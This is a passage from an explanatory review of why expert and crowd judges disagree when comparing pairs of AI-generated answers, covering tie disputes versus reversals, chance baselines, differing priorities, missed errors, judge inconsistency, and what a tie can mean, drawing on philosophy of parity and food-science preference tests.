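Agreement among the graduate students and among the volunteers can also be corrected for chance. Assuming that A and B are equally common, the students' linearly weighted kappa on MT-Bench is about 0.48 for opening questions and 0.53 for follow-ups. Casu and colleagues used the same formula to score each volunteer against the other four, and the average was 0.34. The volunteers agreed less than the students, perhaps because MT-Bench included more pairs with an obvious winner.

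### How many tie disputes would chance produce?

Tie disputes make up between 63% and 70% of disagreements in the studies that report them. Part of that share comes from the tie rate alone, so it doesn't by itself show that experts mostly agree about which answer is better and differ over when to call a tie.

Suppose two judges don't read the answers. Each calls a tie at random on 23% of pairs, the same rate as the volunteers, and otherwise picks A or B with equal probability. They will have a tie dispute on 35% of pairs and a reversal on 30%, so tie disputes will make up 54% of their disagreements. The volunteers' share was 63%, only nine percentage points higher.

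In the three-language study, tie disputes also made up a larger share of disagreements in English than in Korean, where ties were less common. About 33% of the English verdicts were ties, and 18 of the 22 disagreements were tie disputes. In Korean, 17% of the verdicts were ties, and 14 of the 23 disagreements were tie disputes. With so few disagreements, this difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

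A better test compares each kind of disagreement with the rate expected by chance. On MT-Bench's opening questions, reversals occurred in about 13% of comparisons, against 31% by chance, and tie disputes in 24%, against 34% by chance. Among the volunteers, reversals occurred in 16%, against 30% by chance, and tie disputes in 28%, against 35% by chance. In both studies, the judges agreed on the winner much more often than chance would predict, but on what counts as a tie only somewhat more often. This is stronger evidence that ties are a particular source of disagreement than the 63% or 66% alone.

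Reversals are still common. When both judges named a winner, about one in four comparisons among the volunteers was a reversal, as was nearly one in five on MT-Bench. Dropping every tie from an evaluation removes none of these reversals.

### Research reports and opposite winners

Experts can also disagree about the winner far more than this. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) generated unusual research ideas and had an automated system turn them into short research reports. To test whether an LLM judge could rank the reports, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and either verified expertise in computer science or a specialisation in AI or a related field. Each person compared one pair, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. Two experts who read the same pair agreed only 58% of the time.

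Artiles and colleagues don't say whether the experts could call a tie. The LLM judge, which used the same criteria, had to choose a winner, so the experts probably did too. If so, every disagreement was a reversal, and 58% is barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Under forced choice, the figure also limits how often the experts can have been unanimous. With five experts, each of the ten pairs of reports gave ten comparisons between two experts, and 58 of the 100 comparisons were matches. A unanimous vote gives ten matches, a four-to-one vote six, and a three-to-two vote four, so at most three of the ten votes can have been unanimous. If all 50 choices had been coin tosses, there would be at least 58 matches about 9% of the time, so the study is too small to rule out that the experts had no shared view of these reports.

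If the experts could call a tie, chance agreement would be lower, and some of the 42% disagreement would be cases where one expert called a tie and another picked a winner. We should not rank the 58% agreement against the exact-match figures from the other studies until we know whether ties were allowed.

The study is evidence against the claim that experts nearly always agree on the winner. But if the experts had to pick a winner, the study can't show how many of the reversals they would have preferred to call ties.

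### Do closer answers produce more disagreement?

The available evidence suggests that experts disagree more when the answers are closer in quality. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from the human's and less likely to be preferred. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human verdicts for each pair of chatbots, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots had similar win rates and nearly 100% when one was far better. The MT-Bench result measures agreement between a model and people, but there is no obvious reason why two people would show the opposite pattern.

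*ResponseRank* trains reward models using annotator agreement as a sign of how strong a preference is, but warns that such signals are noisy.

A simple model shows what to expect as two answers get closer in quality. Suppose each judge perceives the true gap plus their own random error, and calls a tie if the perceived gap is small. Suppose also that judges call ties on 30% of pairs when the answers are exactly equal in quality. The table gives the true gap in standard deviations of a judge's error.

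| True gap | Disagreements per 1,000 pairs | Tie disputes | Reversals | Tie disputes as a share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 85 | 16 | 84% |
| 1 | 424 | 303 | 121 | 71% |
| 0 | 665 | 420 | 245 | 63% |

As the gap closes, both kinds of disagreement become more common, with tie disputes increasing about fivefold between the first row and the last and reversals about fifteenfold. A judge who errs when one answer is clearly better usually calls a tie rather than choosing the worse answer, but when the answers are equal, errors in either direction are equally likely, so two judges can easily choose opposite answers.

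So a test with many mismatched answers can make disputes about ties seem like a larger share of disagreements than they would be between two strong models. This may also help explain why the GDPval re-grading found so many reversals, since GPT-5 was one of the better models tested.

The model assumes that all judges look for the same thing. If one physician values completeness and another values clarity, each may see a large gap between the same two answers but confidently pick a different winner. This kind of disagreement doesn't necessarily shrink as the answers become less alike.

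MT-Bench's agreement rates probably overstate how well experts would agree about today's leading models, because its six chatbots were far apart in quality. On writing questions, GPT-4 won 61% of the time and LLaMA-13B won 15%. GDPval doesn't measure how well experts agree when comparing leading models with each other either, because it only compares each model with a person.

Tie rates are an even less reliable guide to how close two models are. They fall between 21% and 26% on MT-Bench, on MultiPref, among the five volunteers and in the three-language study, even though the answers came from very different sources. MT-Bench's instructions discouraged ties, and the native speakers had to reserve them for answers they couldn't tell apart in quality. To find out whether ties become more common as models improve, experts would have to compare answers under the same tie instructions.

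## Why do qualified judges reach different verdicts on the same pair?

Two physicians comparing the answers about blood tests after weight-loss surgery could disagree for at least four reasons. They may disagree about what the person asking needs. They may see the same strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently. One may catch a mistake that the other misses. Or one may be so unsure that they would have given a different verdict the next day.

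Each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. A guideline can settle a dispute over a mistake, and collecting more verdicts helps average out individual judges' inconsistency, but neither settles whether completeness matters more than clarity. Most datasets contain only the verdicts, so researchers have to infer the reasons, and the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence that experts disagree.

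### Different readings of the request

Many requests leave out something the judge needs to know. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer describes the server in the first person, while the other shows a database prompt and asks what to do next. The better answer depends on whether the user wanted a description or a simulation, and the request doesn't make that clear.

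When a task leaves out details, experts fill them in from their own experience. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 people with computer science degrees and a background in software engineering compare pairs of short Python programs that solve the same problem. In some pairs, the programs differed in how quickly their running time or memory use grows with input size. The researchers read 20 pairs on which at least one expert had disagreed with GPT-5, and found that the judgments of GPT-5 and some of the experts relied on assumptions about details that the task did not give. For example, GPT-5 favoured code that is fast on average, while an expert might think about the slowest case. Either could be right, depending on whether the program has to meet a strict deadline. Because the researchers chose only pairs with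 a disagreement, the 20 pairs don't show how common such assumptions are.

Before collecting the verdicts, Mokhova and colleagues surveyed 25 programmers, who confirmed that the requirements of a company or project affect how much comments, structure and speed matter. A judge who knows nothing about the project has to imagine what those requirements are.

Researchers can avoid this problem by having people judge answers to their own questions. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and the experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* wrote some of the questions themselves. But only the asker fully knows what they wanted, so there is no equally informed second verdict to compare with theirs.

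### The same strengths, weighted differently

Judges can also agree on everything about two answers except what matters most. Suppose that several judges all give these scores out of 10:

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Answer B | 9 | 9 | 5 |

Each judge then multiplies the scores by personal weights that add up to 1. For a judge with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, A's total is 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.0.

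| Weights for accuracy, completeness and clarity | A's total | B's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 | A |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 7.4 | 8.2 | B |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 7.7 | 7.8 | Perhaps a tie |

If the weight on accuracy stays at 0.4 and the weight on completeness is c, B's lead is 7c − 2, so the answers are level when c is about 0.29. If judges call a tie whenever the totals are within half a point, those whose c is between 0.21 and 0.36 will call this pair a tie. Fairly small differences in weights can therefore lead judges who agree on all six scores to give all three labels.

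Giving different weights to the same qualities can lead judges to different verdicts only when each answer is better in some respect, such as when A is clearer and B is more complete. Comparisons of long answers tend to involve several of these trade-offs.

The code comparisons come close to isolating such differences, because both programs in a pair work and they differ mainly in one respect, such as the number of comments or how far the code is divided into functions. A note described the difference to the experts, all of whom had passed a test of recognising such differences. They rated each pair on a six-point scale with no middle option, from 0 (strong preference for A) to 5 (strong preference for B).

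Three experts judged each pair on a six-point scale. In one pair, both programs calculate Fibonacci numbers, but one has more comments. One expert gave a 5, favouring the version with more comments, and the other two gave a 1. Across all the commenting pairs, two experts differed by an average of 1.93 points. Two people choosing points at random, with equal probability, would differ by an average of 1.94. For readability, the experts' average difference was 1.49. The comparison with chance is rough, because the experts may have used some points more than others, and part of any difference comes from individuals judging inconsistently. Still, these experts seem to have had almost no shared view of how many comments a program should have.

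*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* provides more direct evidence that experts give different weights to the same qualities. Experts in the study both ranked research reports and rated them on separate qualities. One expert's rankings most closely followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and how well the citations supported the claims. The researchers conclude that each expert has a personal standard for a good answer. They may be right, but each expert rated reports on at most ten questions, which that expert had chosen or written, so some of the apparent difference in weights could come from differences between the questions.

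People can also report their reasons. For *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a website where users uploaded their own data and chose between two complete analyses by different models. In the 1,751 votes that came with reasons, users cited completeness 61% of the time, accuracy 48% and better charts 32%. Users could tick several reasons but didn't say which one decided the vote. The researchers did not screen users for expertise. Only one person voted on each comparison, so the votes can't show two people weighing the same pair differently.

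If experts could state their weights, researchers could check whether those weights explain their disagreements. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts' descriptions of their criteria match their scoring. Nine experts in language technology or the IT industry scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness, then described in a questionnaire how they had assigned their scores. The researchers then altered a small language model to imitate each expert, with and without these descriptions.

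Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. It made no difference for one and helped slightly for the other. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. But the model or the method of altering it may have been poor at using the extra text. And because the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, they may have been justifying their scores rather than describing how they reached them.

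### Errors that one judge misses

Judges with identical priorities will disagree if only one notices a serious mistake. The second judge in the example above prefers B by 8.2 to 7.4. Suppose a colleague with the same weights sees that B recommends a dangerous dose and lowers its accuracy score from 9 to 4. B's total falls to 6.2, so the colleague chooses A. Such mistakes are easy to miss in long answers, especially when judges work as quickly as the physicians in the surgery example did.

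It is hard to tell from a verdict whether a judge missed a mistake or thought it unimportant. In 37 of 500 comparisons that Sun and colleagues examined, three LLM judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The users had chosen the more correct report in only 15 of the 37 (41%), while the LLM judges chose it 68% to 78% of the time.

One of the 500 comparisons involved a survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for an event such as death to occur. The user chose one report and all three LLM judges chose the other. Two of the judges said the report they chose correctly handled people whose outcomes were still unknown, and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user's choice had stronger charts. The user may not have noticed its statistical problems, or may have noticed them and still wanted the charts.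 No statistician checked the reports, so the LLM judges could also have been wrong about which was more correct.

Researchers can learn more about why judges disagree by telling them what they may have missed and asking again. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts marked passages that did not help answer the question. Where an LLM judge had marked different passages, the researchers showed the experts its reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or accept the model's answer as a reasonable alternative. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Many of the original disagreements seem to have come from oversights or weak preferences.

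It's also possible that the experts deferred to a confident explanation. The MT-Bench judges who were willing to change their votes after seeing GPT-4's votes may have done the same. One could test this directly by planting known errors in the answers and recording which judges find them, but none of these researchers did so.

### One judge, two verdicts

Even judges with the same knowledge and priorities would sometimes disagree, because people don't always agree with themselves. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days to judge 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 pairs, or 68%. They favoured an answer again 74% of the time if they had first called it much better and 59% of the time if they had called it slightly better, although with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance.

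These were ordinary users, not experts, but they were judging answers to their own questions, so they had not misread someone else's request. The 32% of verdicts that changed may include switches to "about the same" as well as to the other answer, and the researchers don't give separate figures.

A person's agreement with their own earlier verdicts also limits how much two people can be expected to agree. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference on each pair, but that any one verdict departs from it with probability e. Leaving ties aside, two verdicts by the same person match if both follow the preference or both depart from it:

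(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

This gives an e of 0.2, or one departure in every five verdicts. Two people with exactly the same preferences who each departed from them this often would also agree only 68% of the time.

So disagreement between experts is evidence of different priorities only to the extent that it exceeds what their own inconsistency would produce. The 68% figure probably doesn't apply to MT-Bench. Judges there agreed about 81% of the time when both named a winner, so they must have been more consistent than the 68% figure implies.

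The evidence on experts' own consistency is very limited. Lin and colleagues had experts score some of the business proposals again after about three months. Of these scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The researchers don't say how many scores this covers, but the percentages are exact eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. A one-point change is enough to turn a one-point lead into a tie.

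A larger study compared people with themselves across two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students in computer science judge 720 pairs of answers. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two answers directly, with a tie option. Two students judged each pair in both formats. The researchers also converted the separate scores into verdicts, which allows three comparisons:

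| Verdicts compared | Same label | One verdict is a tie | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same student, scores against direct comparison | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two students, both comparing directly | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two students, both using scores | 54% | 32% | 14% |

A student's direct verdict matched their own scores barely more often than it matched a classmate's direct verdict. A student's verdict and scores favored opposite answers less often than two students' verdicts did, but often one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

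Dsouza and Kovatchev also looked for pairs that sharply divided the students in both formats, and found few. The overlap between the two sets of divisive pairs was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the sets are identical. Unrelated sets of about the same size would overlap by roughly 0.11. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of annotators than on the pair itself.

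Ordinary inconsistency could produce the same result. If two answers are so close that both students are unsure, they may happen to disagree in one format and agree in the other. The students did not repeat either format, so we can't separate the effect of the format from this inconsistency.

### Counting the causes

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to count the reasons for disagreement. They took pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and removed those where every verdict was a tie or a slight preference. This left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A dispute between a tie and a slight preference remained only if another judge of the same pair had a strong preference, so the results are weak evidence about the mildest tie disputes.

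The researchers read 100 of the remaining pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause, and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
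| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements, garbled text and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

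In both datasets, the percentages add up to about 160, so a typical pair had one or two causes. Verbosity was the most common cause. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Complexity covers answers written for readers with different levels of knowledge, such as two explanations of Schrödinger's cat. Many of the refusals in MultiPref probably occur because it includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests.

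Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. They say that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influence more than 75% of disagreements.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They inferred the causes by reading the answers and did not ask the judges, so a difference in length that they noticed may not have decided anyone's verdict. They also coded only pairs on which judges had disagreed. Long answers often differ in length even when judges agree, so the 38% and 44% for verbosity would mean more if compared with a figure for such pairs.

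The list has a category for mistakes in the answers but none for mistakes by the judges. If a judge misread an answer, hurried or pressed the wrong button, the researchers would have had to attribute any resulting disagreement to something else. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that such mistakes and changes of mind could account for a large share of disagreements.

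The researchers may have undercounted disagreements caused by mistakes in the answers. If they missed a factual error, they would have attributed the disagreement to length or format. They cite earlier work showing that people's ratings of an answer's correctness almost perfectly match their own ratings of its overall quality. If so, people who disagree about which answer is better often also disagree about which is more correct. The match may come partly from people assuming that an answer they like is right.

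The three researchers did not always agree about the causes either. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

The sample is also small. If the percentages come from the 50 newly coded pairs, as most of the figures suggest, errors played a part in 7 pairs from MultiPref and 12 from HelpSteer2. The 95% intervals for the share of pairs with errors are about 7% to 26% for MultiPref and 14% to 37% for HelpSteer2.

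Still, some of this disagreement is probably not noise. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two judges strongly preferred opposite answers, which is unlikely if both were unsure. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model that could predict from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would divide people. That would be impossible if the disagreements came from carelessness spread evenly over all pairs.

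But we don't know whether error causes most disagreements among experts. About 1,000 crowdworkers judged HelpSteer2, and crowdworkers gave half of the verdicts in MultiPref. They mostly read answers to everyday requests. Mistakes in a long medical or legal answer are harder to find and matter more, so they could easily cause a larger share of the disagreements.

### What expertise changes

A bariatric surgeon is much more likely than a layperson to know which blood-test schedule is wrong. The surgeon also knows how much harm an overlooked deficiency can do, which helps in judging how much completeness should count. But a surgeon has no special authority on whether a busy colleague would rather read a fuller list or a clearer explanation.

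The programmers who judged the code show how experienced people can agree on the facts and still prefer different things. Comments make a program easier to maintain, but too many can get in the way. Mokhova and colleagues would expect an engineer who has struggled with undocumented code to choose differently from one who has had to read through pages of needless comments, though both have learned something useful.

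*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compared experts' judgements on questions near their field with their judgements on questions they had written about topics they knew intimately. When the LLM judge disagreed with them about irrelevant passages, they were more likely to adopt its answer on the questions near their field, and more likely to say that both answers were defensible on their own topics. Deeper knowledge seems to have made them less willing to defer to the model without making them more certain that only one answer was right.

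The experts' overall rankings also matched the model's less often on their own topics, at 57% compared with 65%. Their ratings of how well citations supported the claims matched less often too, at 53% compared with 63%. The researchers suggest that people who know a literature well have more specific expectations of what support a claim needs. Agreement about irrelevant passages was higher on the experts' own topics, at 55% compared with 43%. These figures come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, and they measure agreement with a model, so two specialists might still agree well with each other.

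Experts can score business proposals very differently, but their scores exaggerate how much they disagree about which of two proposals is better. Before Lin and colleagues altered their model, its scores matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2%. Much of that gap could arise because some experts are stricter than others. If a strict expert gives two proposals a 2 and a 3, and a generous one gives them a 4 and a 5, both would choose the second proposal.

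### Clearer instructions and their cost

Some researchers would blame much of this disagreement on vague tasks and poor preparation. Kraus and Kroll argue that clear guidelines, pilot studies and practice rounds remove disagreement caused by confusion or carelessness. The students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study could easily have been confused. They had an hour of training, but the researchers kept the instructions generic and did not define quality, to allow personal interpretations. The students agreed on 59% of the pairs, and might have agreed on more with a definition.

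Some evidence suggests that narrower questions increase agreement. When the experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* ranked reports by overall quality, their rankings matched an LLM judge's scores for coverage only 25% of the time. When the researchers asked them whether each report covered everything they expected, agreement rose to 58–60%. In another test, agreement about citations rose from 50–63% to 69–75% when the experts and the model checked the same claims instead of choosing their own. Two people would probably also agree more if they answered the same narrow question, but the researchers did not measure this.

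Kraus and Kroll do not measure the effect of training either, but their survey shows that a little training may not be enough to make people agree. They gave 80 people definitions, an example and a practice question, then asked them whether various questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.21), but these were hard cases, chosen because two automated classifiers disagreed on them.

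The code comparisons suggest a limit to what training can do. Every expert got full marks on the test of recognising which program had more comments, more separate functions or greater computational complexity, but they still didn't prefer the same programs.

More detailed rules can force people to agree, but they can also make the verdicts worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by how violent they were, and concentrated on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

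The same thing could happen with the scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity. If the instructions required every judge to weight them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and to call a tie when the totals were within half a point, the judges would all call the pair a tie. They would agree only because the person who wrote the instructions had made the decision for them. Readers who cared most about completeness would not learn that B was the better answer for them.

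An organisation can reasonably impose a standard when it has the authority to set one. A hospital might decide that any answer with a wrong fact loses, as in the rule for legal answers in *Inject or Navigate?*, and want its judges to apply that rule consistently. But a researcher who wants to know what physicians prefer can't use the same instruction, because it would replace the preferences the study was meant to measure. For the surgery pair, the researcher could tell the judges who is asking and give them the guideline on blood tests, which would prevent some misunderstandings and missed errors. The judges would still have to decide how much weight to give clarity.

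## What can a tie mean, and what is lost when it is forbidden?

A physician who calls the surgery pair a tie may mean that the two answers are equally good, that the difference is too small to notice, that each answer is better in a different way, that both are unacceptable, or that the physician couldn't or didn't decide. Someone who has to pick an answer would want to know which of these the physician meant.

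| What the judge means | In the surgery pair | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | The answers are equally good overall | Use either |
| A difference too small to notice | B is slightly better, but one reading doesn't show it | Use either, though a small advantage adds up over thousands of answers |
| Strengths that pull in opposite directions | B is more complete and A is clearer | Choose according to the reader |
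| Two unacceptable answers | Both leave out an essential test | Use neither |
| No decision | The physician doesn't know the right schedule, or is in a hurry | Ask someone else |

Datasets seldom distinguish these meanings. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) let annotators choose "both good" or "both bad" and counted either choice as a tie. They also counted an even split of votes as a tie, so five votes for A and five for B could produce a tie even though every annotator had preferred one answer.

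Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate "equally good" from "equally bad" in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. Their judge is a language model that compares two solutions to a mathematics problem, and they keep a label only if at least five of eight attempts agree on it. The "equally good" label would still cover both two sound solutions with opposite strengths and two that are alike.

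Ties that researchers calculate from scores are even harder to interpret. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a statistical method for combining conflicting verdicts, uses an older dataset in which people scored news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. It records a tie when a person's average scores for two summaries are equal, so a summary with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 3 ties with one that has 3, 3, 5 and 5. Experts' scores produced ties 15.9% of the time and crowdworkers' scores 13.9%. Both groups scored summaries one at a time and had no tie option, so these rates don't support the paper's conclusion that the two groups interpret the tie option similarly.

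### Differences too small to notice

Economists usually assume that someone who is indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z, must also be indifferent between X and Z. Luce dropped this assumption in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) because people can't perceive every difference in value. In his theory, a person notices a difference only if it is larger than a threshold, called the just noticeable difference. An ordering with a fixed threshold is called a semiorder.

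Suppose answers X, Y and Z have qualities of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and a judge notices only gaps larger than 0.5. X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, because both gaps are 0.4, but Z beats X, because that gap is 0.8. A classic illustration uses 401 cups of coffee containing from one to five cubes of sugar, each with one-hundredth of a cube more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who likes one cube will easily notice five.

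An analyst who knows that X tied with Y and Y tied with Z therefore can't assume that X would tie with Z. A company that compares each new version of its assistant only with the previous one has the same problem, because every comparison could end in a tie while the assistant slowly gets much worse.

People also seem to have different thresholds for calling a tie. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that crowdworkers agreed much less on whether a pair was a tie (Fleiss' kappa of 0.07) than on whether B was better (about 0.25) or A was better (0.27). The researchers conclude that how large a difference must be to count is unclear and varies between judges.

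Still, some ties reflect small differences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models that had at least 200 decisive votes per pair on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% for pairs that won about equally often. Even between these closely matched models, voters usually named a winner. Two models can win about equally often overall and still give very different answers to a particular question.

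### Strengths that pull in opposite directions

The surgery pair may be a tie of another kind. Some philosophers argue that one option can be neither better than another, nor worse, nor exactly equal to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

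The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Applied to the surgery pair, it has four steps:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a copy of A with one small improvement, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B were not equally good.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equal things must be better than both.

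Chang says that such items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative, and calling them equally creative seems wrong too. Chang argues that they are still comparable by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and one small step up the series surely can't make two artists incomparable, so, step by step, Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo.

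Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this reasoning relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Similarly, adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, but adding enough grains does.

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par if it is rational to prefer either one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If two answers were on a par, two physicians could choose opposite ones and both be reasonable. Recording a single winner would then wrongly treat one of the physicians as mistaken.

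One reply to the small-improvement argument is that the judges may be uncertain. Perhaps B is better than A, or the two are exactly equal, and the judges can't tell. Chang acknowledges that very different things are hard to compare, so in difficult cases we may only be entitled to say that we don't know. Another reply is that "better" is vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, explains that it may be neither true nor false that A+ is better than B, in which case the third step fails. Rabinowicz thinks these two objections make it difficult to prove that any particular pair is incommensurable.

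Luce's threshold can also produce the same verdicts. If X improves from 1.0 to 1.8, it beats its old version but still ties with Y at 1.4, though all three lie on a single scale of quality. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that someone who insists that one option must always be better, worse or equal can use the same judgements to argue that preferences aren't transitive. So if A+ beats A but not B, the original answers probably weren't exactly equal, but we can't yet tell why the judge called them a tie.

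### How to tell one kind of tie from another

Researchers could learn more by improving both answers to make A+ and B+. They would check that the judge prefers each to its original, then have the judge compare A+ with B and B+ with A. The judge should see each comparison several times, mixed in with other pairs, because a single verdict may be a mistake.

If the original tie came from a threshold on a single scale, at least one of the improved answers has to win, because a noticeable improvement to the better answer widens a gap that was already in its favour. In the example, X+ at 1.8 ties with Y, but when Y improves by the same amount, to 2.2, it beats X at 1.0. If neither improved answer wins, a fixed threshold can't explain the original tie.

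When two answers have opposite strengths, a tie can survive a small improvement to either one. In the earlier example with scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity, B's lead was 7c − 2, where c is the weight on completeness. Suppose a judge considers any c between 0.2 and 0.4 reasonable. A leads by 0.6 when c is 0.2, and B leads by 0.8 when c is 0.4. Raising A's accuracy score from 8 to 8.5 adds 0.2 to its total, so the improved answer, A+, beats A whatever the weights, but B still leads by 0.6 when c is 0.4. If B gets the same improvement instead, A still leads by 0.4 when c is 0.2. The judge could reasonably call a tie in either case.

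The table shows what to expect from a judge who is otherwise consistent:

| Reason for the original tie | A+ against A | A+ against B | B+ against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality | A+ wins | A+ wins | B+ wins |
| A is better, but not noticeably | A+ wins | A+ wins | B+ wins or ties |
| Opposite strengths, with no settled weights | A+ wins | Tie | Tie |
| The judge lacks an important fact | A+ wins | Tie | Tie |
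| Both answers are unacceptable | Tie, unless A+ is acceptable | Tie, unless A+ is acceptable | Tie, unless B+ is acceptable |
| The judge isn't reading carefully | Tie or a random choice | Tie or a random choice | Tie or a random choice |

The results look the same whether the tie came from opposite strengths or a missing fact, which is the problem raised by the reply from uncertainty. To tell which it was, the researchers could show the physician the relevant guideline and repeat the comparison. If the physician now picks a winner, the tie probably came from not knowing the right schedule. If the tie remains, it probably has more to do with the difficulty of weighing completeness against clarity. A sceptic could still say that the physician would choose a winner after learning even more, and no experiment can rule that out.

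When a judge calls every comparison a tie, the researchers could rate each answer separately and add a pair with one clearly good answer and one clearly bad one. A judge who called ties because both answers seemed unacceptable will choose the good answer in the new pair, but a judge who isn't reading the answers may not.

The improvements have to be small, because a large enough one would settle almost any comparison. Researchers should also analyse each judge separately. If half the judges always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, a small improvement will not change the even split, even though no judge called a tie.

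Food researchers already use repetition to test preferences. In *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications*, 208 consumers tasted fermented milk products twice, and the researchers treated a preference that flipped as no preference. But someone with a slight preference can also choose differently the second time.

### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers have also tested whether people report a preference between identical samples. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and people had a single "no preference" option, about 30% chose it and the rest said they liked one chip better. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, likewise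 found that most people reported a preference between identical samples of chips, orange juice or cookies.

People may assume that a test has a difference to find. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014) changed the instructions to counter this assumption. The share of people reporting no preference between identical samples rose from about 20–35% to 80–90%.

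Jeon and colleagues found that moving the "no preference" option on the response sheet made no difference, but offering two or three such options raised their combined share to as much as 60%. AI researchers who replaced a single tie button with one for each kind of tie might therefore get more ties as well as more informative ones. In some of the tests, Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans, so tie rates may also depend on who the annotators are.

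Kim and colleagues found slightly fewer false preferences when people scored each sample separately. The six-point scale produced the fewest, which they attribute to its having fewer points. Two scores are more likely to match on a shorter scale, even if the person's opinion hasn't changed. Ties derived from five-point scores, as in HelpSteer2, may be common for the same reason.

Identical samples provide a baseline for a test's tie rate. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses the "identicality norm", the share of people who state a preference between identical samples of a given kind of product. It warns that one proposed test too often finds a difference that isn't there unless the norm is estimated from a very large sample.

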